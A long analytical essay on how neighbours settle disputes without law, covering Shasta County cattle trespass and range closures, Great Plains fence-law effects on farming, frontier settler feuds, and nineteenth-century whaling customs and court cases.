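Long-established ranchers took pride in not calling officials about trespass, but ranchette owners did call, usually the Animal Control Officer, Brad Bogue, or the Brand Inspector. Bogue said that half of his callers already knew whose animal it was, so they probably expected the owner to pay more attention to an official than to them. The owner usually removed the animal. If the trespass continued on closed range, officials might mention impounding or prosecution, which was mostly a bluff. On open range, they would warn the owner that the Board of Supervisors might have to close the area. Heinz's call to the sheriff seems to have achieved nothing.

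Heinz next tried to get money from Ellis directly. When three of Ellis's animals broke through his fence, he kept them for three months without telling Ellis. He later said he had meant to return them at the next round-up. Ellis eventually found out and asked for them back, and Heinz agreed on condition that Ellis pay for their pasture. Ellis replied, "You know I'm good for it." Heinz let the animals go and sent a bill. Ellis refused to pay it, and called Heinz "boy" whenever he brought it up. Heinz's neighbours might not have sympathised, since the only rancher who told Ellickson of paying such a bill thought sending it had been a "cheap move".

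On 8 January 1981 Heinz filed a small claim for $750 to cover property damage, feed and boarding. Ellis kept an attorney on retainer, and eight days later he sued Heinz for $1,500 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. He alleged that Heinz had shot two of his cows on federal land, and he also wanted compensation for the weight that the three captured animals had lost. Heinz said the shooting charge was a lie meant to scare him. He hired an attorney, who threatened to sue Ellis for malicious prosecution. They settled in December 1981. Ellis agreed to pay $300 in damages and $100 towards Heinz's legal fees, and his insurance company paid both sums.

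Heinz had a good case, although he had weakened it by not reporting the captured cattle to the state. His fence appears to have met the legal standard, which would have made Ellis liable even on open range. Yet it took Heinz eleven months to get $400, while facing a claim for $11,500. Excluding his own attorney's fees, Ellis lost more from one rustled yearling than from the lawsuit.

Tom Hailey was the only other trespass victim in the area known to have consulted an attorney. His dispute with Curtis McCall ended in a small payment without going to court. In both disputes the law favoured the victim, who turned to an attorney only after trying to settle informally and coming to think the other man dishonest. Other residents described the four men as "bad apples" or "odd ducks". Heinz and McCall had arrived in the late 1970s, and Ellis a few years earlier. Hailey's roots in the area went back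 much further, but he spent much of his time outside the county.

In *Order without Lawyers*, a review of Ellickson's book, Brigham (1993) accepts that neighbourliness had broken down in these cases. But he argues that they are weaker evidence that law is irrelevant to disputes, because the people who went to attorneys believed they were entitled to legal protection.

### Two campaigns to close the range

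Any resident could ask the Board of Supervisors to close the range in an area by drawing the area's boundary on a petition and collecting any number of signatures. The Board's staff would then draft an ordinance and announce a hearing, and opponents usually had time to organise their own petition.

The Round Mountain campaign of 1973 began with complaints about three traditionalists. Paul Totten leased about 30 square miles of forest, and his cattle had found a path from there to John Woodbury's alfalfa. Bob Moquet, who came from a pioneer family, believed he had a divine right to run cattle loose in the mountains and ignored complaints. Ward Kearney managed several hundred cattle for a Redding doctor and let them drift down among the ranchettes and onto a busy highway. Steve Mattingly, one of the petition's organisers, was himself a cattleman. He bred registered Galloways behind fences and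 did not want Moquet's hybrid bulls near his cows.

Seventy-two people signed the petition, and in March Mattingly sent it to John Caton, the district's newly elected supervisor. Caton asked the petitioners to wait a few months while he tried to mediate. That summer mountain cattle got into Woodbury's alfalfa more than a dozen times, and Woodbury said he telephoned Caton each time. Few people attended the Board's hearing in December, and the minutes do not mention anyone from the Cattlemen's Association. The Board voted four to one to close the 56 square miles. The cattlemen soon regretted not fighting the closure and named the area "Caton's Folly". Over the next decade Caton persuaded the Board to reject every other closure proposed for the north-eastern foothills.

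Ellis had annoyed motorists as well as ranchette owners. His herds held up traffic for up to an hour, and vehicles hit his cattle on the Oak Run Road about half a dozen times. In the spring of 1981 Caton told Ellis that he would support a closure unless Ellis fenced the most dangerous three miles of the road. Ellis promised to but did nothing all summer.

That autumn Heinz drew up a petition to close 96 square miles, enough to cover everything Ellis ran. Some of his allies wanted to try mediation first, but he did not consult them. In the petition, which got 42 signatures, he blamed the "inconsideration and abuse of the open range law of one rancher". Caton publicised it at once and showed it to Wayne Thompson, a sheep rancher, who collected 146 names for keeping the range open. The Cattlemen's Association, which the Board's staff had begun to notify of closure petitions, added 24 more.

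Caton reminded Ellis of his promise. By the hearing on 2 February 1982, Ellis's men had put up three miles of five-strand fence, at a cost of perhaps $10,000. Six people spoke for the closure and thirteen against it. Caton recommended leaving the range open, but said the Board should consider closing four square miles around Heinz and his neighbours if the trouble continued. The supervisors unanimously rejected the petition.

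Beef prices had fallen, and a week or two before the hearing Ellis's banks had begun to repossess his cattle. Heinz moved to a new house in Redding a few days after the vote. Before leaving in May for a farm 100 miles to the south, Ellis had his ranch hands destroy the fence along the road.

### Why the threat of closure worked

Ranchers feared closures because they mistakenly believed that closed range would make them liable for road collisions. On open range, they said, "the motorist buys the cow". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, any extra insurance a rancher might have wanted after a closure would have cost only about $10 a year. The review reports Ellickson's explanation that the mistake lasted because open range marked cattlemen as important people in a county that was filling with newcomers. They did not like to admit that they cared about status, and liability for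 collisions gave them a practical reason to oppose closures.

The belief was false, but that did not matter for this purpose. A ranchette owner's threat to gossip about Ellis did not bother him, but a closure would have applied to him whatever he thought of his neighbours. It could also be permanent, because according to Astral Codex Ten the supervisors cannot reopen a closed area.

A closure also affected every rancher in the area, which gave the others a reason to control whoever was causing trouble. When complaints came in, Caton's predecessor, Norman Wagoner, called the local ranchers together and told them to pressure the offender or risk losing the open range. But a closure aimed at Ellis would also have affected people who had done nothing wrong, which probably helped Thompson collect his signatures.

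The threat got Ellis to build a fence that helped motorists but not ranchette owners such as Heinz, whose land lay between the fence and Ellis's ranch. The threat no longer influenced him once he was leaving.

### Yngvesson's objection

Ellickson treats Ellis and Heinz as exceptions to an order that the other residents maintained without the law. Yngvesson sees feuds like theirs as part of how residents make that order. In her view, residents were fighting, partly through the law, over whether Shasta County would remain cattle country. Even Moquet and his brother, both traditionalists, filed small claims against motorists who had killed their cattle, partly to influence a new judge.

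Yngvesson doubts that ranchers and ranchette owners were equal enough in influence to count as a close-knit group. She also thinks that calling someone a "bad apple" protected the standing of established cattlemen, who presented themselves as the model of good neighbours. She argues that the law influenced which losses people saw as trespass and which they accepted as part of country life. Officials discouraged some victims from complaining by telling them about cattlemen's open-range rights.

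She offers another explanation for the lack of lawsuits. Many courts treat quarrels between neighbours as "garbage" cases and dismiss them or send them to mediation, and suing over a small loss costs more than it brings in. A ranchette owner with little money might put up with the damage because he has no better option.

Ellickson's evidence shows that the two closure campaigns did not simply set ranchers against newcomers. A cattleman helped lead the first, and the ranchette owners on his side won by four votes to one. At Oak Run a respected ranching family supported Heinz, while Larry Brennan drafted the petition against Heinz even though he had lost hay. However, ranchers had an organisation, the Cattlemen's Association, and the Board's staff notified it of petitions. Ellickson does not say how many of the 146 people who signed to keep the range open were ranchers, so the count does not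 show what most ranchette owners wanted.

The cost of going to court could explain why some ranchette owners kept quiet, but not why ranchers did not even claim on each other's insurance. Ellickson's small sample over-represented people already involved in disputes or closure campaigns, so he could easily have missed people who wanted to complain but thought it pointless.

Yngvesson is right that law mattered in Ellis's case. Caton got the fence by threatening to change the legal status of the land, and creditors enforcing their debts did more to end the trespasses than any neighbour did. Ellickson's narrower finding, that the type of range did not affect how residents settled ordinary trespasses, still holds.

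Residents described the four men to Ellickson as "odd ducks" in 1982, after the disputes. It is therefore unclear whether the men went to attorneys because they did not fit in, or whether residents came to see them as misfits for having done so.

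## Did fence law change farming elsewhere?

Shasta County had too little farming to be a good test of whether trespass law affects farming. Vogel (1987), in *The Coase Theorem and California Animal Trespass Law*, examined Coase's claim against California law. The Great Plains offer a larger test, because hundreds of counties there changed their trespass rule, often more than once, while settlers were still deciding where to farm.

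### Fence laws on the Great Plains

Huang (2023), in *Fence Laws*, traced every change in county fence law from 1850 to 1930 across eight states, from Minnesota and Iowa to Colorado and New Mexico. There were 568 changes. Most legislatures began with open range, which suited a thinly settled frontier where cattle grazed free. (New Mexico already had many farms when it became a territory, and in 1851 its legislators made stock owners liable because they thought it impossible to fence the fields.)

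Farmers moving west wanted closed range because fencing was expensive where there were few trees. According to an 1872 report to the House of Representatives, the country's fences cost nearly as much as the national debt. That year a speaker at the Kansas State Agricultural Society claimed that closed range would at least double immigration to the state.

Some legislatures compromised. In 1868 Iowa made owners liable for damage their animals did at night, and in 1865 Colorado restrained stallions, sheep and pigs but not cattle. In 1874 Kansas let each county choose whether to close its range. 39 per cent of counties did so at once, and 58 per cent had by 1885.

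Some of these laws also included a simple way to enforce them. In Minnesota from 1865, a landowner who caught animals on his land at night could hold them and ask a justice of the peace to appoint three disinterested townspeople to value the damage. This took much less effort than a lawsuit, so landowners there may have found the law easier to use than ranchette owners near Oak Run did.

### Comparing counties across a border

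Huang compared 350 pairs of adjacent counties that had the same fence law at one census, but where only one county had changed it by the next. If wheat rose from 10 to 14 per cent of farmland in the county that changed its law, and from 10 to 12 per cent next door, the estimated effect of the change in law would be 2 percentage points. Subtracting the neighbour's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both counties alike, such as the price of wheat or a drought. Huang also checked that soil and climate in the paired counties were, on average, equally suited to corn, wheat and alfalfa.

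The draft of January 2023 gives these results:

| Outcome | Liability moved to stock owners | Liability moved to farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat, share of farmland (average 11%) | up 2.3 points | down 1.8 points |
| Corn, share of farmland (average 17%) | up 1.6 points | no clear change |
| Fodder crops, share of farmland (average 9%) | no clear change | down 3.2 points |
| Farmland, share of county (average 54%) | no clear change | down 9.0 points |
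| Rural population density | no clear change | down 7.5% |
| Value of crops | up 8.6% | no clear change |
| Value of livestock products | no clear change | up 8.1% |
| Homesteads, share of new land titles (average 19–23%) | up 6.2 points | no clear change |

These effects are moderate. On a 160-acre farm that would have grown about 18 acres of wheat, closing the range added fewer than four acres. The effect on homesteads is larger, about a third of the average. Homesteaders got federal land by settling on it, usually in small plots, which cost the most per acre to fence. A square plot of 160 acres needs two miles of fence, or 66 feet per acre, while a square mile needs four miles, or 33 feet per acre. Closing the range spared homesteaders that expense. It had no clear effect on cash purchases of land, which were often larger.

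The results contradict a flat claim that trespass law is irrelevant, but not Coase, who thought the rule would matter unless bargaining were free. A farmer on the open Plains might have had to bargain with every stock owner whose animals could reach his corn.

### Why one direction seemed to matter more

In the 2023 draft, making farmers bear livestock damage reduced the amount of land farmed, but relieving them of that burden did not increase the amount. Huang's explanation is that the cost of enclosing land deterred settlers, whereas making ranchers restrain their animals did not affect settlement. A plausible mechanism is that a farmer who loses the protection of closed range must soon build a fence, accept the damage or leave land unplanted, while a farmer who gains that protection may already have a fence. He can stop repairing it and plant grain outside it, which would raise wheat and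 corn acreage without adding farms.

Some of this asymmetry may be chance. Wheat changed by similar amounts whichever way liability moved. When liability moved to stock owners, farmland rose by an estimated 2.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that this gain was smaller than the 9-point loss. The same calculation does not show a clear difference in size between the two effects on population, or between the two effects on total output.

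Huang's later results also changed the pattern. According to the abstract of a May 2024 talk, listed in Northwestern University's *Seminar in Economic History* (2024), moving liability to stock owners increased farmland, machinery and grain production. Moving it to farmers reduced the share of land that settlers bought for cash but had no effect on homesteading. An earlier abstract by Huang reports the same asymmetry and no detectable effect of the rule on how concentrated landholding was. The explanation for the 2023 pattern therefore no longer fits, because relieving farmers of the damage did bring land into farming. Cash purchases may have fallen because ranchers had less reason to buy pasture where the law let their cattle graze on unfenced land.

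Closed range is associated with more grain or higher farm output in every version, including the summary in Huang's *The Impact of Innovation, Regulation, and Market Power on Economic Development* (2023). That finding deserves more confidence than any explanation of the asymmetry.

### Did the law cause the difference?

Counties did not receive their fence laws at random. In *Fence Laws vs. Herd Laws*, Sanchez and Nugent (2000) studied Kansas in 1875, when about half the counties had chosen each rule, and found that the interests of local groups helped explain the choice. Farmers and cattle raisers were not simply opposed, since some crops and livestock go well together. A county filling up with wheat farmers might have closed its range because of them, and would have grown more wheat whichever law it had. Huang's method removes lasting differences between neighbouring counties, but it cannot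 remove a difference that develops as farmers move in, even if the counties have equal soil.

The comparison may also count the same settler twice. If a family picks a closed county over the open one next door, the first gains a farm and the second loses one, so the measured gap widens by two farms. Some of the effect could therefore come from farmers choosing between counties rather than from additional farming. Farmland prices also did not clearly rise after a closure, which is odd if the protection was worth much to farmers. Huang suggests that land values move too slowly for the change to show within a decade.

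The draft also gives average farm output as about $1,031 an acre on land worth $37 an acre. The units must be wrong, so only the percentages are useful.

Fence law also seems to have changed farming in the American South. According to Kantor and Kousser's *Common Sense or Commonwealth?* (1993), most of the thinly settled South had open range before the Civil War. Counties and states closed it in the decades afterwards. Huang cites two other studies of the region, which found that closing the range could significantly increase farm values and crop production.

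### How settlers treated one another's animals

Census returns don't record whether a farmer telephoned his neighbour, sued him or reached for a gun. Ellickson looked for evidence of what neighbours did in the nineteenth century and gave up. The historian Peter Karsten had been collecting such evidence from diaries, letters, newspapers and court cases for a different project. In *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, he used it to study how British settlers in North America, Australia and New Zealand handled straying animals between 1630 and 1910.

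Neighbours in settled communities often handled disputes much as those in Shasta County did. John Galbraith, who farmed in Ontario in the 1830s, had neighbours who cut down one of his sugar trees, took his horse and sleigh without asking, and let their calves damage his orchard. He complained in his diary and seems to have taken it no further. Charles Tripp, a New Zealand sheep farmer, was blunter. In December 1867 he sent a neighbour a formal demand to share the cost of their boundary fence, and the neighbour agreed within a week. Some years later, another neighbour's rabbit-killers burned one of Tripp's huts and killed the mule tethered to it. Tripp offered them the use of his other huts and mules, and asked the neighbour to share the cost if they did it again.

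The first generation or two of settlers got on much worse. Quarrels over pigs, hens and broken fences lay behind several of the witchcraft accusations at Salem Village in 1692. In Ontario in 1842, a farmer named Toomy shot William Oliver dead in a quarrel about cattle. Two families on New Zealand's South Island were barely civil to each other for about 40 years because one had shot the other's pig. Courts offered little help, at least in the United States, where one nineteenth-century observer thought that about one crop-damage suit in twenty recovered anything. Karsten suspects the observer sided with the crop farmers but finds the claim plausible.

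Relations were worst between settlers and native peoples. Colonial governments made rules to protect native crops, and in 1632 Massachusetts ordered Sir Richard Saltonstall to give a native leader a hogshead of corn for the damage Saltonstall's cattle had done. But settlers widely ignored such rules. At Okommakamesit, about 30 miles from Boston, native farmers gave up some 150 acres to the English because English cattle ate everything planted there.

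In New Zealand, Europeans fenced their crops and let their cattle roam, while Maori left their crops open and tied up their cattle or drove them elsewhere. Either custom protects crops if everyone follows it. Where the two met, European cattle walked into Maori fields and each side could blame the other. In 1852 a Taranaki settler named Bayley asked his Maori neighbours to share the cost of a fence. They refused, so he left his wheat unfenced, and when their cattle ate it he injured some of the animals. The owners asked for compensation, and when he refused they seized some of his household goods. A magistrate eventually awarded Bayley ten shillings. War broke out in Taranaki within a decade, and Karsten thinks quarrels like this one helped cause it.

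### Were these neighbours irrational?

Karsten concludes that Ellickson's model predicts the behaviour of settled neighbours of the same culture much better than Coase's does. But he objects that both men treat people as rational and self-interested. Many settlers made themselves poorer out of anger, and many people cared more about fairness than profit. Economists can call every obstacle to agreement a transaction cost, including differences of language and values, but Karsten thinks this only restates that agreement was difficult. He would add psychology and anthropology to the model.

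He is right that a term that covers every obstacle doesn't explain any of them. But some of his examples of irrational conduct look fairly sensible. In Sydney in 1806 and 1807, Gregory Blaxland's sow kept getting into John Bennett's crops. Bennett warned Blaxland and then shot the sow, and he told the court that no single raid had been worth a lawsuit. The court made him pay for the animal, minus the damage to his crops. Shasta residents made similar threats, which work only if somebody occasionally carries one out.

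The rational model also predicts trouble on a frontier, where newcomers might soon move on and knew nothing about one another's past behaviour. The New Zealand case is harder to explain with this model, because punishing a breach keeps the peace only if both sides agree on what counts as a breach. If each side thinks it is punishing the other's breach, the same threats of punishment lead to a feud.

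A referee called Karsten's evidence anecdotal and pointed out that economic theory expects some bargains to fail. Karsten answered that he had found very many failures among early settlers, and very little bargaining at all between settlers and native peoples. But he gives no count, and quarrels leave more records than quiet settlements do, since neighbours who settled quietly had no reason to go to a magistrate. His evidence shows that feuds were a real part of frontier life, but not how common they were.

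### How both findings can be true

Ellickson studied what neighbours do after a cow gets in, while Huang's data cover where people farm and what they plant. The law could easily have little effect on the first and a large effect on the second, because a family choosing a homestead cannot know whether its future neighbours will be considerate but can find out whether the county makes stock owners pay. This is the best-supported explanation for the different findings. In Huang's 2023 and 2024 abstracts, the gains from closed range came from farming more land, with no detectable change in average productivity. The farmers of Okommakamesit, whom neither law nor custom protected in practice, responded by leaving.

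The cost of fencing probably mattered too. Shasta ranchers on grassland had their own reasons to fence, and wire was cheap by then. On the Plains, most changes in the law came before barbed wire arrived in about 1875. *Barbed Wire* (Hornbeck 2009) starts from the risk that other people's livestock would damage unfenced farms without compensation. Huang cites its finding that the wire increased settlement, land values and productivity. If fencing costs explain the difference, fence law should have mattered most before barbed wire and in counties without timber. Huang's 2023 draft does not compare those periods or places, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

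The size of the losses supports the same conclusion. A wheat farmer could lose much of a year's income in a night, while a Shasta rancher typically lost some grass. Losses as large as the farmer's are worth a lawsuit and hard to overlook for the sake of good relations. Karsten notes that Ellickson interviewed few crop farmers, and thinks people growing crops for income might come closer to bargaining as Coase expected. Huang's results for wheat and corn are consistent with this, but they don't include the damage animals did.

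The evidence that frontier neighbours were strangers comes almost entirely from Karsten's cases, since no census recorded how well people knew one another. The idea still explains his feuds well, but it is less useful for explaining the Plains results, because a county's farmland could grow after a closure whether or not its residents spoke to one another.

Even in Shasta County, the clearest response to the 1973 closure was that many mountain lessees gave up their leases, a decision about where to run cattle.

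## Nineteenth-century whalers: who owned a struck or drifting whale

The ranchers and farmers in the earlier cases argued about damage, but seldom about whose steer had caused it. Nobody owned a whale until somebody caught it, and two crews often helped catch the same one. One ship's crew might harpoon a whale that broke away, and another ship's crew might kill it with lances hours later. Or a crew might kill a whale, anchor it for the night and come back to find strangers stripping off the blubber.

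A single whale was worth a great deal. Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, cites court cases that valued two whales from the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, at $2,350 and $3,000, when the average American family earned $600 to $800 a year. Whalers came from several countries, though around 1846 the United States had more than 700 whaling ships and all other nations together had 230. Crews met far from any court, on voyages that could last three years or more.

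Whalers did sometimes fight. According to the historian Deal's *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish*, European crews in the early seventeenth century fought over the harbours of Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, occasionally with weapons, until the nations divided the harbours before the 1619 season. Under a code the Dutch enacted in 1695, a crew that killed a whale in the ice and could not take it aboard owned it only while one of them stayed beside it, presumably because his shipmates were then sure to come back. The code did not cover two ships chasing the same live whale, and British and American whalers had no written code.

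Ellickson argues that whalers relied on custom instead of law to decide who owned a struck or drifting whale. He used whaling to test his theory that close-knit groups develop rules that serve their members' joint interest. He reasoned that such rules would reduce the time crews spent arguing and the number of whales they lost because nobody had enough reason to do part of the work.

### Three rules for three kinds of hunt

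Before 1800, British crews in the Greenland fishery followed what Ellickson calls the fast-fish rule. A whale belonged to a crew as long as a line, or anything else, connected it to their boat. If it broke free, alive or dead, anyone could take it. The name comes from Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick*, in which a whale is either a "fast-fish" or a "loose-fish". These crews hunted right whales, which swim slowly and put up little fight, so a line usually held and the crew that did the hardest work got the whale. Right whales often sank when they died, which forced the crew to cut the line. The carcass rose some days later, when the ship that had killed it might be far away, so it made sense to let the finder have it.

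Sperm whales were harder to hold because they swam faster, dived deeper and could capsize a boat, so American crews often tied the harpoon line to a drogue, a float about two feet square that tired the whale and showed where it was. Under the fast-fish rule, a crew that used a drogue would have owned nothing. The American custom, "iron holds the whale", gave the first crew to harpoon a whale the sole right to it, as long as they kept up the chase and claimed it before anyone else began "cutting in", or stripping the blubber. A crew that had killed a whale could plant a waif in it, a pole with a small flag, and had a reasonable time to come back. This let them pursue the rest of the school, which they would have lost if they had stopped to secure each carcass.

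In a few places, custom divided the whale. Around the Galápagos Islands, a crew that had put a drogue on a sperm whale shared it equally with the crew that took it. Finback whales swam too fast to harpoon, so fishermen off Cape Cod shot them with explosive lances. A shot whale sank at once and came up or washed ashore one to three days later. It belonged to the crew that had shot it, who could prove their claim by the mark on the lance, and whoever found it on the beach got a small reward for sending word.

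Ellickson also lists rules he thinks whalers never adopted. If a whale belonged to whoever had hold of it, a ship could let another crew exhaust the animal and then pull it away with a stronger line. If it belonged to whoever killed it, nobody would gain by wounding a whale or bringing in a lost carcass. Giving it to the first boat in the water would have made crews launch too early. Giving it to the first crew with a "reasonable prospect" of a catch would have led to arguments about what was reasonable.

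### One whale under each rule

Suppose crew A harpoons a whale worth $3,000, the line breaks, and the whale swims off with the harpoon still in its side. Crew A rows after it, but crew B, from another ship, reaches it first and kills it.

| Rule | Crew A gets | Crew B gets | What they may argue about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-fish | $0 | $3,000 | Whether A's line still held when B struck |
| First iron | $3,000 | $0 | Whose harpoon went in first, whether A was still in pursuit, whether A made its claim in time |
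| Equal split | $1,500 | $1,500 | Whether A had struck the whale at all |

The fast-fish rule is the easiest to apply between two crews chasing the same whale, since a line either holds or doesn't, but it can discourage crews from striking first. Suppose that getting close enough to plant the first harpoon costs a crew $1,600 in labour, danger and lost time, and that finishing off the whale costs another $500. (These costs and the odds below are only illustrative.) A $3,000 whale is worth catching at a total cost of $2,100. If nine lines in ten hold, as they might with a right whale, the first strike brings in $2,700 on average, which covers both costs. If only half the lines hold, as they might with a sperm whale, it brings in $1,500, less than the cost of the strike itself. Each crew then does better to wait for another to strike first, and the whale may escape them all.

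Under the first-iron rule, the crew that strikes first can expect the full $3,000 as long as it keeps up the chase, so it attacks. But a second crew may spend $500 killing the whale and then have to hand it over. The rule also gives crews three questions to quarrel about, instead of the one left by the fast-fish rule.

An equal split works better for a school of whales than for a single whale, where each ship's $1,500 share is less than the $1,600 that the first strike cost. Suppose a ship comes upon ten sperm whales and has time to put drogues on all of them but to kill only four. With an equal split, it earns $12,000 from the four and $9,000 as its half of the other six, and later ships earn $1,500 for each of the six they finish off. Under the first-iron rule, the first ship would lose its claim to the six when it stopped chasing them, so it would gain nothing by putting drogues on them.

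Half the whale would be far too much for someone who found it on a beach and only had to send a message. The Cape Cod custom of a small reward fits that case, though it leaves room for argument about the amount.

### How captains held one another to custom

Whalers had no association or officials to enforce these rules. Ellickson argues that the rules worked because whalers were a close community, even though they hunted across whole oceans. In 1857, half the whaling ships in the United States berthed at New Bedford, Massachusetts. Many of its whalers came from the island of Nantucket, the leading port of the previous century, where most families were related. By 1812, 149 Nantucket men had commanded British whaling ships. Whaling captains who met at sea also often visited each other for several hours, which they called a gam. They swapped news of whales, carried each other's letters and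 traded supplies.

A captain who kept another crew's whale could therefore expect people at home to hear of it before he returned. Ellickson infers this from the conditions and does not report a captain who lost his reputation that way. Deal (2010), in *Laws of Honour*, describes peer pressure, physical intimidation and arbitration by the captains of nearby ships as other means of enforcement. In the Greenland fishery, a boat that had harpooned a whale raised a flag to signal this, as did its ship, and other crews presumed that the line held unless they had convincing evidence otherwise. Captains in the ice also had reason to stay on good terms, because they might soon need rescue by a rival who had lost a whale to them.

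In the repeated game described at the start, such pressure weakens when people expect their dealings to end. Ellickson tentatively sees signs of this in the lawsuits. The first reported American decision on who owned a whale taken at sea dates from the 1850s, more than a century after Americans began whaling. Five such decisions came from disputes in the Sea of Okhotsk, nearly all about whales caught between 1852 and 1862, when the American industry was shrinking. In two of the five, both ships came from New Bedford. Ellickson suggests that captains near the end of their careers had less to lose from a quarrel, but five cases are too few to show much.

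### What the courts made of the customs

Ellickson claims that whalers' norms "created law", because judges in about a dozen reported British and American cases accepted any custom that a party could prove. But in some of the best-known cases, judges did not need a custom to reach a decision.

In *Taber v. Jenny* (1856), the crew of the *Hillman* had killed a whale, anchored it and marked it with a waif, and another crew found it and cut it up. Judge Sprague ruled that the whale had become the *Hillman*'s property when its crew killed and secured it, just as a boat still belongs to its owner after he anchors it and leaves. In *Bartlett v. Budd*, another case from the Sea of Okhotsk, a crew had anchored its whale and gone ashore for the night, and by morning the whale had drifted off without its flag. The finders argued that custom gave a drifting whale to whoever cut it up before the first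 crew claimed it. The same federal court in Massachusetts held that they had not proved such a custom, and doubted that it would be valid if they had.

Custom did decide *Swift v. Gifford*, which Judge John Lowell heard in that court in 1872. A boat from the *Rainbow* harpooned a whale, which escaped with the harpoon and line and outran its pursuers. Crews in boats from the *Hercules*, unaware of the chase, met the whale and killed it. The *Rainbow*'s captain then came up and said they would find one of his harpoons in it, which they did. He took the whale, and the owners of the *Hercules* sued for its value, about $3,000.

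Under the common law, a hunter owns a wild animal only once he has taken possession of it, so the *Hercules* had the better claim. But both sides had agreed in writing that experienced witnesses would testify to a uniform first-iron custom among the whalers of Nantucket and New Bedford. Lowell upheld the custom and dismissed the suit. He reasoned that an exception would not confuse anyone else, because the common-law rule affected practically no other trade. He also thought judges should uphold reasonable customs to prevent dangerous quarrels. But he limited his ruling to crews in active pursuit, and did not think an old harpoon in a whale's side should by itself prove ownership. Judge Sprague had reached the same result in 1863 in *Bourne v. Ashley*, where a witness traced the custom back to 1800.

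The Cape Cod custom came before Judge Nelson in *Ghen v. Rich* (1881). Ghen, who hunted from Provincetown, shot a finback in April 1880. Three days later a man named Ellis found it on the beach at Brewster, 17 miles away. Instead of sending word to Provincetown, Ellis auctioned the whale to Rich, who boiled down the blubber for oil. Nelson upheld the custom and awarded Ghen $71.05, the value of the oil less the cost of extracting it. He wrote that nobody would hunt finbacks if "any chance finder" could keep the catch. Ellis was not in the whaling trade, and he seems to have ignored the custom without worrying much about what whalers would think of him. Nelson remarked that both sides cared more about settling the question than about the money, and he awarded no costs.

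### Deal's challenge

Ellickson learned about whaling customs mostly from court reports, and he warned that the evidence was fragmentary. He doubted, for example, that New Englanders had followed the first-iron rule as uniformly as the parties in *Swift* agreed they had. In *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms*, Deal (2011) read the whalers' testimony in the trial transcripts and depositions of two of the Okhotsk cases and concluded that the fleet had no settled custom for a court to adopt.

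In *Swift*, one of the two, the parties had agreed on what the custom was, so Lowell heard nothing against it. Deal thinks Lowell misunderstood what whalers did, and that legal scholars then took his opinion as proof that the whole North Pacific fleet had followed a single rule.

The other was *Heppingstone v. Mammen*, which the Supreme Court of Hawaii decided in 1863. The crew of the *Oregon*, a ship from the German state of Oldenburg, had badly wounded a bowhead, a relative of the right whale, and was about to lose it when the *Richmond* of New Bedford killed it. The whale yielded 150 barrels of oil and 2,000 pounds of whalebone. The *Richmond*'s captain handed over the carcass and asked for half, but the *Oregon*'s captain refused. The witnesses contradicted one another, and Deal found no norm in their testimony. The court divided the whale equally, as the *Richmond*'s captain had proposed.

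According to Deal, crews settled disputes over struck or drifting whales one by one, with compromises that suited the people involved. They had a shared idea of honourable conduct and some general maxims, which even experienced captains often understood poorly. Deal argues in *The Law of the Whale Hunt* that judges wanted a custom that all whalers respected, because the ships flew the flags of competing nations and such a custom would spare a court from preferring one country's law to another's. In his view, the courts "largely invented what they were looking for", and whalers went on ignoring them.

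A quarrel of 1812 in the Greenland fishery, where the fast-fish rule should have been at its clearest, shows the kind of negotiation he has in mind. William Scoresby, the 22-year-old captain of the *Resolution*, sent his boats to help another British ship, the *John*, captained by his father, with a whale it had harpooned. The *John*'s harpoon came out, and the *Resolution*'s crew killed the whale and claimed it as a loose fish. Scoresby agreed that this was the rule, but thought that "the laws of honour" gave the whale to the *John*, since his boats had only joined the chase to help. His men answered that the *John* had fallen too far behind to catch it anyway, which would have been irrelevant under the fast-fish rule but matters a good deal under the first-iron rule. Scoresby offered to split the whale. His father seemed to accept, then lost his temper and threatened a lawsuit, which he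 never brought, and the *Resolution*'s crew began cutting up the whale.

Within a single afternoon, these men had argued from all three of Ellickson's rules. But quarrels are the cases most likely to leave a record, and a captain who saw another boat's line in a whale and rowed away had little reason to write about it. *Swift* contains some evidence of a working custom. The captain of the *Hercules* gave up a $3,000 whale as soon as he saw the other ship's harpoon, and Lowell wrote that he did so because he knew the custom. The owners of the *Hercules*, not the captain, sued. Deal also accepts that whalers everywhere would have given some advantage to the first boat to fix a harpoon, but he doubts that they agreed on how much.

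### Did the rule follow the whale?

Ellickson's theory also requires that whalers used the fast-fish rule where whales were docile and the first-iron rule where they fought. Deal's research on the Greenland fishery counts against this. A geography book of 1778–79 reports that when a whale broke loose, Greenland crews returned it to the crew whose marked harpoon was in it. In 1792 Scotland's highest civil court applied much the same rule to a whale from the Davis Strait, west of Greenland. Ellickson cites a 1794 report of the same case as authority for the fast-fish rule. The whales in the Sea of Okhotsk were mostly bowheads, also a fairly passive species, yet Americans there claimed them under the first-iron rule. Ellickson had noticed that rules varied by fishery and not by species. He suggested that each fishery might have adopted the rule that suited its most valuable whale, since a separate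 rule for every species would have been hard to manage.

History can't be rerun, so Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012) simulated a small whale fishery in the laboratory for *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*. Groups of six students moved stick figures around a screen and earned a dollar for each moving circle they pulled in with a "line". If two of them pulled in the same circle, each got 25 cents and the other 50 cents were lost. They played 13 rounds in pairs, then 13 in the full group, and could chat between rounds. The instructions never mentioned whales or suggested a rule.

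Players could buy a plain line for 10 cents or a coloured one for 20. The coloured line worked no better, but it dyed the circle in the thrower's colour. The dye is a waste of money under a fast-fish rule, but under a first-iron rule it is evidence that the thrower struck first. The researchers could therefore estimate which rule a player was following from the lines the player bought, and from whether a player who caught somebody else's marked circle shared any of it.

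Six groups hunted "right whales", which a first line caught 75 per cent of the time. Another six hunted "sperm whales", which moved 50 per cent faster, and a first line caught these only 25 per cent of the time. The researchers expected groups to use the fast-fish rule more with right whales and the first-iron rule more with sperm whales. They found no significant difference in the use of either rule, and the averages differed in the opposite direction from the one they expected. All six sperm-whale groups threw more fast-fish lines than first-iron lines, and hardly anybody shared a catch.

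The groups differed much more in whether they had any rule at all. Three of the right-whale groups agreed in the chat to leave a circle alone once somebody had a line on it, and in the last six rounds they averaged 1.8 wasteful strikes a round, compared with 8.0 for the other three. The sperm-whale groups averaged 4.3, after an adjustment for the extra lines that the harder prey needed. In a disorderly group, buying a plain line is weak evidence of a rule, because plain lines were also cheaper.

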